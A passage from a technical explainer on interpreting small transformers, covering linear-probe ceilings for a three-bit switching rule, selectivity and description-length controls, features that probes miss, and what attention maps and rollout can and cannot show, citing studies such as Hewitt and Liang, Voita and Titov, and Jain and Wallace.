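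A probe for the label is more informative. Any linear probe on that vector amounts to a linear function of the bits, $g(s,a,b)=w_s s+w_a a+w_b b+c$, which predicts 1 when *g* is positive. To be right on every input, *g* would have to be positive for (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), whose label is 1, and negative for (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), whose label is 0. But both pairs of inputs add up to (1, 1, 1), so

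$$g(0,1,0)+g(1,0,1)=g(0,0,1)+g(1,1,0)$$

The left side would have to be positive and the right side negative, which is impossible, so a linear probe on the three bits must get at least one of the eight inputs wrong. One that predicts 1 when 2*a* + *b* − *s* is greater than 1.5 gets exactly one wrong. If the eight inputs are equally common, the best accuracy is therefore 7/8, or 87.5%, and only a higher score shows that the model has combined *s* with the other bits and not just carried all three side by side.

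The 87.5% figure needs some care in practice:

- It is a ceiling, and logistic regression may not reach it. With perfectly balanced data, logistic regression gives *a* and *b* equal weight and *s* none, and is undecided whenever *a* and *b* differ. Small imbalances in the sample then settle those cases, and accuracy can be anywhere from 62.5% to 87.5%.
- It rises when one branch is rare. If *s* = 1 in only 10% of inputs, a probe can make its one error on an input that occurs 2.5% of the time, and the ceiling becomes 97.5%.
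- A wide MLP with random weights will usually make the label linearly decodable too, because it computes many non-linear combinations of the bits. A score above the ceiling shows that the bits have been combined, but attributing this to training requires a comparison with an untrained model.
- The ceiling applies only to linear probes. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the switch for itself from the three separate bits and reach 100%.

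Probes for *a* and *b* become informative when the researcher scores them separately for each value of the switch *s*. In the two-layer model, the second layer attends to *a* when *s* = 0 and to *b* when *s* = 1, so the readout position holds only *s* and the selected bit. A probe for *a* is therefore always right when *s* = 0 and at chance when *s* = 1. The table compares this model with the one-layer model and with a model that retains only whether *a* and *b* are both 1.

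| What the readout vector encodes | Probe for *a*, all inputs | Where *s* = 0 | Where *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*, *a* and *b*, side by side | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *s* and the selected bit | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| whether *a* and *b* are both 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The last two rows have the same overall accuracy, but only the second row shows a model that selects between the bits. In that row, the figures for the two branches are reversed for *b*. The same pattern appears if the vector encodes only the label, because the label equals *a* whenever *s* = 0. The split therefore shows that the model has selected between the bits by this point, but not how.

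Training a separate probe on each branch is also useful. For example, the model might store a single number that equals *a* when *s* = 0 and 1 − *a* when *s* = 1. A linear probe trained on either branch alone recovers *a* perfectly, but one trained on all inputs does no better than chance, because reading *a* from this number requires knowing *s*.

### Selectivity and description length

A probe is itself a trained model, so some of its accuracy may come from what it has learned and not from what the activations make easy to read. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model, for the part of speech of each word. In their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it occurred. ELMo could not have learned these random labels,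 so they reasoned that a probe could predict them only by memorising the label of each word. They defined

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Three of their probes were almost equally accurate on the real task but differed widely in selectivity:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
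| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the control task, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer and penalising large weights both improved selectivity, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve it. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

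Other researchers objected to the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in the control task. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises, so the two tasks differ in more than the randomness of their labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real one. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot contain the information needed for a random task.

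Random-label controls can fail in small transformers. If the vocabulary has no more tokens than the embedding has dimensions, the token embeddings are normally linearly independent, so a linear probe can reproduce any labelling of the tokens exactly. Giving each token a random label then produces a control accuracy of 100% at the embedding layer, and no probe can have positive selectivity (task accuracy minus control accuracy). The researcher needs a control that matches the shortcut the probe might take.

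*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts its controls in this way. Its probes predict whether patching in a given hidden state from a language model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can predict only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The paper measures selectivity with the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Compared with the shuffled control, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes at the layers examined, so they had evidently learned something besides position. It averaged 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. For a switching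 rule, the equivalent control would shuffle the feature's values among inputs on the same branch.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that includes the effort needed to achieve it. They imagine that two people both have the activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ but only one has the labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$. The description length is the number of bits this person must send for the other to reconstruct the labels. In the online version, the sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without any model, at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits each for *K* classes. Both people then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat this until all *S* blocks are through:

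$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels. If a few examples are enough to learn how the activations encode a feature, the probe soon predicts well and the remaining labels take few bits to encode. If the probe has to memorise, many labels take nearly as many bits as they would without a probe before it becomes accurate. In another version, the variational code, the code length directly includes the information in the probe's weights.

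On ELMo's word embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on part of speech and 96.3% on a control task with random labels, so judged by accuracy, the random labels seemed better encoded. But the online code took 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones, and the variational code gave the same ordering. The variational method also removed unneeded neurons during training. At the first layer above the embeddings, it left 55 and 35 neurons in the probe's two hidden layers for the real task, compared with 272 and 260 for the control. Description length also separated trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy did. In a further experiment, a version of ELMo with random weights above the embeddings still gave 95.7% accuracy at its first layer, against 97.8% for the trained model, but its online code was about 50% longer.

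Selectivity subtracts what a probe can memorise, and description length penalises memorisation. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, because either one is easy to game on its own. These corrections strengthen the evidence that a model encodes a feature, but not that it uses the feature.

### Features that models encode but do not use

In the same study as the earlier experiment with an irrelevant letter *c*, Ravichander and colleagues also trained models to decide whether one English sentence follows from another. In one version, they kept only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the trained models for tense, using sentences in both tenses. The probe was 82.8% accurate for one recurrent network, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on an equally large sample of ordinary data.

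Most of this information came from word embeddings taken from a model trained on other text. With random starting embeddings, the probe's accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, against a chance level of 50%, but it was still almost the same whether or not tense varied in training. These lower figures are a better guide to small transformers trained from scratch, which start without pretrained embeddings.

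Hermann and Lampinen trained vision networks to classify images by shape, texture or colour, then probed for all three features. Training made the relevant feature easier to decode than in an untrained network and the other two harder, though they stayed above chance. When two features both predicted the label perfectly, the one that was easier to decode before training was always much easier to decode afterwards. The other sometimes became harder to decode than in the untrained network. An above-chance score can therefore come from a feature that training has suppressed, and a comparison with the untrained network is needed to detect this.

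More recent work explains why training can add such features as well as leave them in place. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied small transformers that predict the next token at every position. They call a feature useless at a position if an optimal prediction of the next token there does not require it. They then split the training signal, the gradient of the loss *L* with respect to the model's weights, into three parts for any chosen layer and position:

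$$\nabla L=\nabla L_{\text{direct}}+\nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}}+\nabla L_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct part comes from the next-token prediction at that position and passes through the activation there. The pre-cached part comes from predictions at later positions, where attention heads can attend to this activation. The shared part does not pass through the activation, but it can still change what the model computes there because a transformer applies the same weights at every position.

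Rofin and colleagues tested this account on two-layer models. In one task, a sequence begins with random tokens and continues with whichever tokens most often followed "A" in the random part. A model can solve this by having its first layer mark each token that comes right after an "A" and its second layer attend to the marked tokens. The mark doesn't help predict the next token during the random part, yet linear probes could recover it from the first layer's output. The probes did substantially worse when the researchers blocked the pre-cached signal or used separate weights for the two parts of the sequence, and the feature was most fragile when they did both. Without the pre-cached signal, the models could not learn the task.

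A feature is "useless" here if it doesn't help with the prediction right after it, but it may still be used elsewhere. Later positions use pre-cached features, so a researcher who looked only at the immediate prediction would wrongly dismiss them. Weight sharing, however, can produce copies of a feature at positions where nothing ever uses them. In a classifier trained only on its final answer, the other positions make no predictions of their own and so receive no direct training signal. Anything the model learns to compute there must come from pre-caching or weight sharing.

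Rofin and colleagues extended the analysis to board squares in a model of the game Othello and to small models trained on children's stories. Blocking the pre-cached signal in the story models made them much worse at their task, raising the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations scored about the same as before.

A model may also encode a feature before it learns to use it properly. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, split a network into a representation φ(*x*), the vector just before the output matrix, and a readout *W*, the output matrix itself:

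$$f(x)=W\,\varphi(x)$$

They train a new linear classifier on φ(*x*) and compare its accuracy with the model's. If the new classifier does much better, φ(*x*) contains information about the label that *W* does not use. They apply this and other measures to grokking, or delayed generalisation, on modular addition, the composition of permutations and sparse parity. In their version of sparse parity, the label is the parity of three fixed bits out of 40. A linear function of the raw bits can match it on at most 75% of inputs, a limit that corresponds to the 87.5% ceiling for the three-bit rule.

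One measure used by Chou and colleagues is the number of random dimensions one must keep for the classes to remain linearly separable. A smaller number means that the representation separates the classes more robustly. Across tasks and architectures, between 5% and 50% of the measure's total fall on test data came before test accuracy began to rise. Over the same period, updates to the readout favoured the training examples. Chou and colleagues conclude that the representation improves gradually while the readout is still fitted to the training data. This supports the view that a model with low accuracy may still have learned relevant features. However, separability is a property of the whole representation, so the measure does not identify which features have improved.

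### Features that linear probes miss

A feature can be important to the output and still account for little of the variance in the activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained a four-layer network on 32 input bits to give two separate outputs, the value of one bit and the parity of four others. It learned both perfectly, but the single bit accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer than the parity. A plot of the first two principal components showed only two clusters, one for each value of the single bit, and the parity appeared in later components. Training the network on the parity before the single bit narrowed the gap but did not close it. A probe would probably miss a feature like the parity if the researcher discarded the smaller components beforehand or penalised large weights too heavily.

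No linear probe can detect some other features, because no single direction separates their values. In 2026, BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, set a puzzle about such a feature. A network labelled short texts for eight independent yes-or-no features, such as whether a text was a question or mentioned food, each with more than 95% accuracy. The network was a frozen sentence encoder followed by a small MLP, and solvers had to examine 64 activations after the MLP's second hidden layer. Linear probes recovered seven of the features almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.995. For the eighth, whether the text mentioned a country, a linear probe's AUROC was 0.487, no better than chance, but a probe with one hidden layer reached 0.987.

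The network stored the missing feature, whether a text mentioned a country, as distance from the centre of a plane in the 64-dimensional space. Texts that mentioned a country lay near the centre and the others lay further out in several directions, so no straight line in the plane could separate the two groups. One axis of the plane also encoded food. The sign of a text's position on this axis indicated whether it mentioned food, and the distance from zero indicated whether it mentioned a country.

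A non-linear probe can compute a feature itself, so its success did not show whether the network used this encoding. One solver tested this by moving activations within the plane while leaving everything else unchanged. Moving the activations of texts without a country towards the centre changed the network's answer about countries in 82.1% of cases, and moving those of texts with a country outwards changed it in 99.2%. The other seven answers hardly changed.

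The linear probe would have succeeded before the ReLU, where the network also had a linear copy of the country feature, mostly in neurons whose values were negative for nearly every text. The ReLU set those values to zero and erased the copy. The next layer converted distance from the centre back into a form that a linear probe could read. The solver suspected that the puzzle's designers had trained the network to hide the feature at this layer, so the case shows that such encodings are possible but isn't evidence that they are common.

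For a follow-up task, the same solver trained a network whose encoding followed a switching rule. Three of the other features selected one of eight neurons, and that neuron stored whether the text mentioned a country. The selected neuron held the right value for 99% of test texts, but a linear probe on the whole layer was 63.6% accurate. Training a separate probe for each setting of the three features would have avoided this problem, as training one for each value of *s* does in the three-bit example.

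### Conclusions that a probe score permits

If a linear probe clearly beats the raw input, an untrained model and a suitable control, training has made the feature easier to read at that point in the model. A later layer could use the feature, but the score doesn't show that any layer does. The score also doesn't prove that the model encodes the feature the researcher had in mind, because, as Ravichander and colleagues note, a probe detects only some property correlated with the one of interest. In the three-bit example, a probe for *a* reaches 75% accuracy on a vector that encodes only the label.

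If a probe predicts the label more accurately than any linear function of the input could, and more accurately than a probe on an untrained model, training has taught the model to combine the relevant features. The probe itself can be checked on the final vector at the readout position. The model's output matrix is a linear classifier on that vector, so a well-fitted linear probe for the label should be at least about as accurate as the model. If it is much less accurate, the probe was poorly fitted, perhaps because it had too few examples or too strong a regularization penalty.

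A low probe score shows that this type of probe, trained on this amount of data, could not recover the feature at this place. The feature may be encoded non-linearly, or in a way that depends on the branch. It may also be at another position, where a later attention head can still read it.

Even a perfect probe can score at chance on a feature that the model has already used. In a model that follows the three-bit rule, the final vector may encode only the label, which is independent of *s*. A probe for *s* then scores at chance, although the model needed *s* to compute the label. If the score for *s* falls to chance in the last layer, the model may have ignored *s* or used it in an earlier layer. Probes for *a* and *b*, scored separately for each value of *s*, can help to distinguish these cases, because they show whether the model kept the right bit. Testing whether the prediction depends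 on the encoded value of *s* requires changing that value at a layer where it is still present, for example by erasing the direction that the probe found.

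## Reading attention maps

A probe shows what the vector at one position encodes, but not where the information came from. Attention maps show how much weight each head gives to each position. For a head at the readout position $r$, the weight $\alpha_j$ on position $j$ is proportional to $\exp(q_r\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})$.

These weights are the actual numbers the model computes with, not estimates, but they don't by themselves measure each token's importance. A weight doesn't show what the head moves, what earlier layers had already put at position *j*, or what later layers do with the result.

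### Rows, averages and rollout

The simplest way to read an attention map is to look at the readout position's row in each head. In a one-layer classifier, no other row can affect the prediction.

Researchers often average the maps of a layer's heads into a single map, which no longer shows where each head attends. If one head puts all its weight on *a* and another puts all its weight on *b*, the average gives half the weight to each, as it would if both heads attended evenly to *a* and *b*.

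From the second layer on, heads attend to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input tokens. In the version that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) writes out, one averages the heads of each layer into a matrix $\bar A^{(\ell)}$, mixes it equally with the identity matrix, and multiplies the results over all *L* layers:

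$$\hat A^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12\bar A^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}$$

The identity matrix stands for the residual stream. The equal split is a convention and does not depend on the actual size of the head's output. The 2020 paper also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each input token to a later position. Attention flow is much slower than rollout because its running time grows with the fourth power of the sequence length rather than the square.

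The two-layer model for the three-bit rule (the label is *a* if *s* = 0 and *b* if *s* = 1) is a good test of rollout. Suppose its first layer copies *s* to the readout position while every other position attends to itself, and its second layer attends only to the selected bit. When *s* = 0, rollout gives *a* a score of 0.5, *s* and the readout token 0.25 each, and *b* zero. When *s* = 1, the scores of *a* and *b* are swapped. These scores summarize each input fairly, but their average over all inputs is 0.25 for all four tokens, which doesn't show that the model switches between *a* and *b*.

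*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses dataset averages to describe the overall pattern of propagation in transformers trained for regression. It treats that pattern as a property of the rollout calculation, not as the exact evolution of the hidden states. Rollout also leaves out the MLP and the class scores, so the rollout scores in the example would be the same even if the MLP discarded everything the heads passed to it.

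### A large weight on a small vector

Position *j* contributes $\alpha_j f(x_j)$ to a head's output, where $f(x_j)$ is the vector that the head would add for that position at full weight. The contribution therefore depends on the size of $f(x_j)$ as well as on the weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose measuring its length, $\lVert\alpha_j f(x_j)\rVert$. Take a head that attends mostly to a separator token:

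| Position | Weight | Length of *f*(*x*) | Length of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| *a* | 0.15 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| *b* | 0.05 | 4.0 | 0.20 |

The separator receives 80% of the attention but accounts for only 9% of the total length of the contributions, while the bit *a* receives 15% of the attention and accounts for 68%.

Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, a 12-layer language model. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put large weights on separator tokens, and that changing those weights did not affect its predictions. On 992 Wikipedia sequences, the weight on a separator and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06. This supports the suggestion that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to collect. BERT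 also seemed to use vector length to play down common words. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but attention weights hardly depended on word frequency (0.06).

Length is a better guide than weight alone, but it can still mislead. Suppose a head maps the tokens for the two values of *a* to the vectors (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1), and gives both the same weight. Both contributions are long, but flipping *a* moves the head's output by only 0.2 times the weight, because the first component is the same for either value. The difference between the contributions of a feature's possible values is a better measure of how much of that feature's value the head carries. Whether that difference matters depends on the direction in which later parts of the model read it.

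### What one layer can show about a switch

In the one-layer model for the three-bit rule, the sequence consists of *s*, *a*, *b* and a readout token that is the same in every input. Dividing the weight on *a* by the weight on *b* cancels the softmax denominator:

$$\frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_b}=\exp\!\left(\frac{q_r\cdot(k_a-k_b)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

In the first layer, the query depends only on the readout token and its position, and each key depends only on the token at its own position and that position. The ratio of the attention weights on *a* and *b* can therefore vary with the values of *a* and *b*, but not with *s*, so a single head in this layer cannot learn to favour *a* over *b* when *s* = 0 and *b* over *a* when *s* = 1.

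The separate weights can still change with *s*. Suppose $\exp(q_r\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})$ is 1 for *a*, 1 for *b*, and for *s* is 1 when *s* = 0 and 8 when *s* = 1, and that the readout token's own share is negligible. The weight on *a* is then 0.33 when *s* = 0 and 0.1 when *s* = 1. Someone who plotted only the attention to *a* might conclude that the model switches away from *a* when *s* = 1, but the weight on *b* falls by the same amount.

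A model can follow the switching rule correctly even if its attention map doesn't change. The even-handed head described earlier gives the same weights on every input, and the MLP then selects between *a* and *b*.

This solution depends on each bit having its own pair of tokens. If all three bits share the tokens 0 and 1, a head that attends to them equally adds them along the same direction, and the readout position receives only the number of ones. It then can't distinguish (0, 1, 0) from (0, 0, 1), although their labels differ, and the best possible accuracy is 75%. Unequal weights solve the problem, even when the attention map is the same for every input. With weights in the ratio 4:2:1, the sum takes a different value for each of the eight inputs, and a sufficiently wide MLP can compute the label from it.

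There are two ways for attention to switch within one layer. If *s* itself stands at the readout position, the query depends on *s* and the ratio can change. The other way needs two heads, each of which turns away from its preferred bit when that bit is irrelevant:

| | On *a*, *s* = 0 | On *b*, *s* = 0 | On *s*, *s* = 0 | On *a*, *s* = 1 | On *b*, *s* = 1 | On *s*, *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
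| Head 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Head 2 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.455 | 0.095 | 0.45 | 0.095 | 0.455 | 0.45 |

Head 1 always gives *a* nine times as much attention as *b*, and Head 2 does the reverse, as the formula requires. Head 1 moves nine tenths of its attention to *s* when *b* is the relevant bit, and Head 2 does so when *a* is. If each head adds its attention weight on a bit to the class 1 score when the bit is 1, subtracts it when the bit is 0, and adds nothing for *s*, the selected bit has a total weight of 0.91 and the other 0.19. The score therefore always has the sign of the correct answer, and the model follows the rule exactly without an MLP. Here the average over heads shows the switch more clearly than either head's ratio of *a* to *b*.

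### What changes with a second layer

With a second layer, one head can switch between *a* and *b* by itself. In the two-layer model described earlier, the head's query depends on *s*. If *s* comes before *a* and *b*, the first layer can instead copy *s* to their positions, so that their keys depend on it.

To see whether a head switches between *a* and *b*, a researcher has to average its attention maps separately for each value of *s*, as with probe scores. Averaged over all inputs, a head that switches perfectly gives half its weight to each of *a* and *b*, just like a head that splits its weight evenly on every input. Even a clear difference between the branches only shows that the switch affects where the head attends, because the MLP may not use the head's output.

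Interpreting the second layer's attention maps also requires knowing what the first layer did. The first layer may have copied *b* to the position of *a*, so a second-layer head that appears to use the wrong bit, *a*, may be using *b* correctly.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Much of the debate about what attention weights reveal dates from 2019 and concerns models built before transformers became standard. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. An attention layer then combined these vectors into a single summary for the classifier.

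Jain and Wallace ranked words by attention, by gradient and by the effect of leaving each word out. According to *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), the attention ranking agreed only weakly with the other two. Jain and Wallace also shuffled the attention weights at random, and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output almost unchanged. They easily found such weights for many inputs, and concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

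In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding standard, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer, regardless of what happened before that layer. Their models sorted texts into five or ten classes. For each text, they set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They then did the same for a randomly chosen weight.

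In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, 7.6% to 12.2% of texts, depending on the dataset, changed class when the item with the most attention was removed but not when a random item was. The reverse was much rarer. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the class. When Serrano and Smith removed items one after another until the class changed, ranking them by gradient often required fewer removals than ranking them by attention. In every model with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words before the attention layer), the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

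In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Serrano and Smith suggest that recurrent encoders spread the information from a few words across many positions, so that no single position is indispensable. This is probably their most useful finding for small transformers, because a transformer's first attention layer works on unmixed token embeddings, as in the models without an encoder, while every later layer works on mixed vectors.

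In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted that attention disagreed with the other importance measures but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each input instead of computing them from the model's parameters, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought it unsurprising that many different weightings of a long text give the same yes-or-no answer, because they thought attention could be one of several possible explanations.

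The three-bit rule supports the point about alternative weights. In the two-layer model, swapping the second layer's weights on *a* and *b* leaves the answer unchanged when *a* = *b*, which is half of all inputs, and always makes it wrong on the other half. A test that averages over all inputs would make attention seem only half as important as it is to the model's choice between the bits.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention by training versions with the attention weights fixed to be equal. On two news datasets, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell by less than 0.01, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both datasets because attention could hardly explain predictions that did not depend on it. On predicting diabetes from hospital records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained eight more models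 from different random starting points to see how much attention normally varies. Attention was stable for film-review sentences but fairly arbitrary for patients without diabetes, so unusual weights found by a search mean less for those patients.

Another test measured how well a simpler model, an MLP that sees one word at a time, could classify when given the attention weights. The adversarial weights in the last row come from a model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to predict like the original but with different attention weights.

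| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the MLP | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights worked better than the MLP's own on all four datasets, so they must contain some information about which words matter. The adversarial weights were much worse than the LSTM's on three datasets, but on the anaemia dataset they were just as useful, despite being quite different.

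None of these numbers transfers directly to transformers. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only LSTMs, and Serrano and Smith note that they left out multi-head attention, scaled dot-product attention and self-attention, all of which standard transformers use. Later studies gave mixed results. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* reports a study that found attention consistent with other measures on tasks involving two texts, but not on tasks with one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites work finding that transformer attention follows syntactic structure and can therefore help to explain a model as a whole. *Order in the Court* (2021) found that explanation methods in general agreed poorly, particularly on a transformer-based model. If explanation methods often disagree, a disagreement between attention and gradients does not show which of them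 is wrong.

The underlying objections still apply. Many sets of attention weights can give the same answer, vectors in later layers mix several tokens, and a model's output may barely depend on its attention pattern. The equal-weights check takes little compute in a small transformer and tests the last possibility directly.

### Why attention concentrates in one theory and not in another

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets of several types, such as "[()]". To predict a closing bracket, a model must know the type of the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The natural method is to keep a stack of open brackets, so one would expect attention to point to the bracket on top. Earlier researchers had reported such patterns.

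Wen and colleagues prove that a model can solve the task without them. They assume that the first layer outputs only each bracket's type and its depth of nesting. A model that is optimal for strings of every length must then let matched pairs cancel in the second layer. Leaving out the normalisation, for any query *q* from a closing bracket at the end of the string,

$$e^{q\cdot k_{\text{open}}}\,v_{\text{open}}+e^{q\cdot k_{\text{close}}}\,v_{\text{close}}=0$$

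where each *v* is the vector that the head would add for that bracket at full weight. The equation ties the attention weights to the vectors, so a model can give the opening bracket twice the weight of the closing one if the closing one's vector is twice as long. The map shows only the weights. What it must satisfy is that the ratio of weights within a pair stays the same whichever closing bracket comes last, and completely uniform attention satisfies that.

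Uniform attention can work because the matched pairs cancel, leaving only the unmatched opening brackets, with at most one at each depth. The MLP can then pick out the deepest. The even-handed model for the three-bit rule splits the work between attention and the MLP in the same way. The proof uses a six-layer MLP, which is deeper than usual, but models that Wen and colleagues trained with uniform attention also reached over 99% accuracy.

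The researchers then trained two-layer models with one head in the ordinary way. These models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention maps did not look like a stack. To compare maps, the researchers summed the squared differences between two models' attention weights on the same 16-bracket string. Across 40 random starting points, the average was 2.20 with position vectors and 2.27 without, not far below the 2.85 for purely random maps. When they fixed the first layer to output type and depth, the average fell to 0.24, so maps from different random starts were much alike. Maps still differed between learning rates and between ways of encoding type and depth. Although the theorem shows that many solutions exist, training may not reach all of them.

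Most of these models also did poorly on strings about 16 times longer than those in training. The more a model violated the cancellation condition, the worse it did, and training it to violate the condition less improved its accuracy. Examining weights and vectors together can thus reveal something about behaviour that an attention map alone does not, although the attention of some bracket classifiers does predict their behaviour on unfamiliar strings.

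Zhang, Meng and Cao (2025), in *Transformer Learns Optimal Variable Selection in Group-Sparse Classification*, reach almost the opposite conclusion for a different task. Each input has *D* groups of random numbers, $x_1,\dots,x_D$, drawn from a normal distribution. The label depends on one group, $j^*$, which is the same in every input:

$$y=\mathrm{sign}(x_{j^*}\cdot v^*)$$

The model has one attention layer with a single head and no MLP. Zhang and colleagues start all its weights at zero, train them together by gradient descent, and prove that attention ends up almost entirely on the relevant group. On a new input, with probability at least $1-e^{-\Theta(\sqrt D)}$, every position puts a weight of at least $1-e^{-\Theta(D)}$ on that group, where Θ hides constant factors. In experiments with four and six groups, the average map was also concentrated on the relevant group, although the theorem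 is for large *D*.

Attention has to concentrate here because nothing after it can remove the other groups. The model multiplies each group by the same vector and adds up the results, so any weight on an irrelevant group adds noise to the answer. With uniform attention, the best possible accuracy is

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt D}$$

which is only two thirds for four groups. Adding an MLP after a uniform head would not help, because the head has already added the groups together along the same directions. The three-bit rule with shared tokens has the same problem.

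| | Wen and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant positions | change from input to input | the same in every input |
| After attention | an MLP that can select | a direct sum into the class score |
| Can the head's output keep the inputs apart under uniform attention? | yes, by type and depth | no, all groups share the same directions |
| What the theorem describes | all optimal models of a given form | the model that gradient descent reaches |

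The most important difference is whether later parts of the model can still separate the relevant information from the rest, because attention only has to select it if they can't. Small transformers with an MLP and distinct tokens are closer to the case where they can. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues also doesn't cover switching rules, since its relevant group never changes. The attention pattern it predicts depends almost entirely on position, so it would be useless for choosing between *a* and *b* according to *s*.

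### Describing heads by rules and by patterns

Attention maps show where a head attended on particular inputs. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) try to predict what a head will do on any input. They worked with GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, and used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. For each direction in a head's output, they looked for rules that describe it in terms of the directions in the head's input.

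In a skip-gram rule, a specific earlier token followed by a specific current token activates the output direction. For example, "if" followed by "then" explained most of the activity of one direction in the first layer. In an absence rule, a different earlier token suppresses the output, often by drawing attention away from the token that would have activated it. The two-head solution to the three-bit rule works this way, with the token for *s* taking attention away from *a* in Head 1 when *s* = 1. In a counting rule, activating and suppressing tokens compete, and the output depends on which kind occurs more often.

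Friedman and colleagues tested how well the skip-gram rules predicted whether an output direction was active, using 100 directions per head. About 100 rules were enough to describe most directions well, but directions in later layers required more rules and had lower F1 scores. The test was fairly easy because it compared the inputs that activated a direction most strongly with inputs that did not activate it at all, so a rule could pass and still be wrong about weak activations.

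Absence rules are common, though the paper variously puts them at over a quarter, over a third and a majority of directions. They matter for switching rules because examples of strong activation rarely reveal them. Someone who looked only at inputs where Head 1 delivers *a* would see no sign that *s* can stop it.

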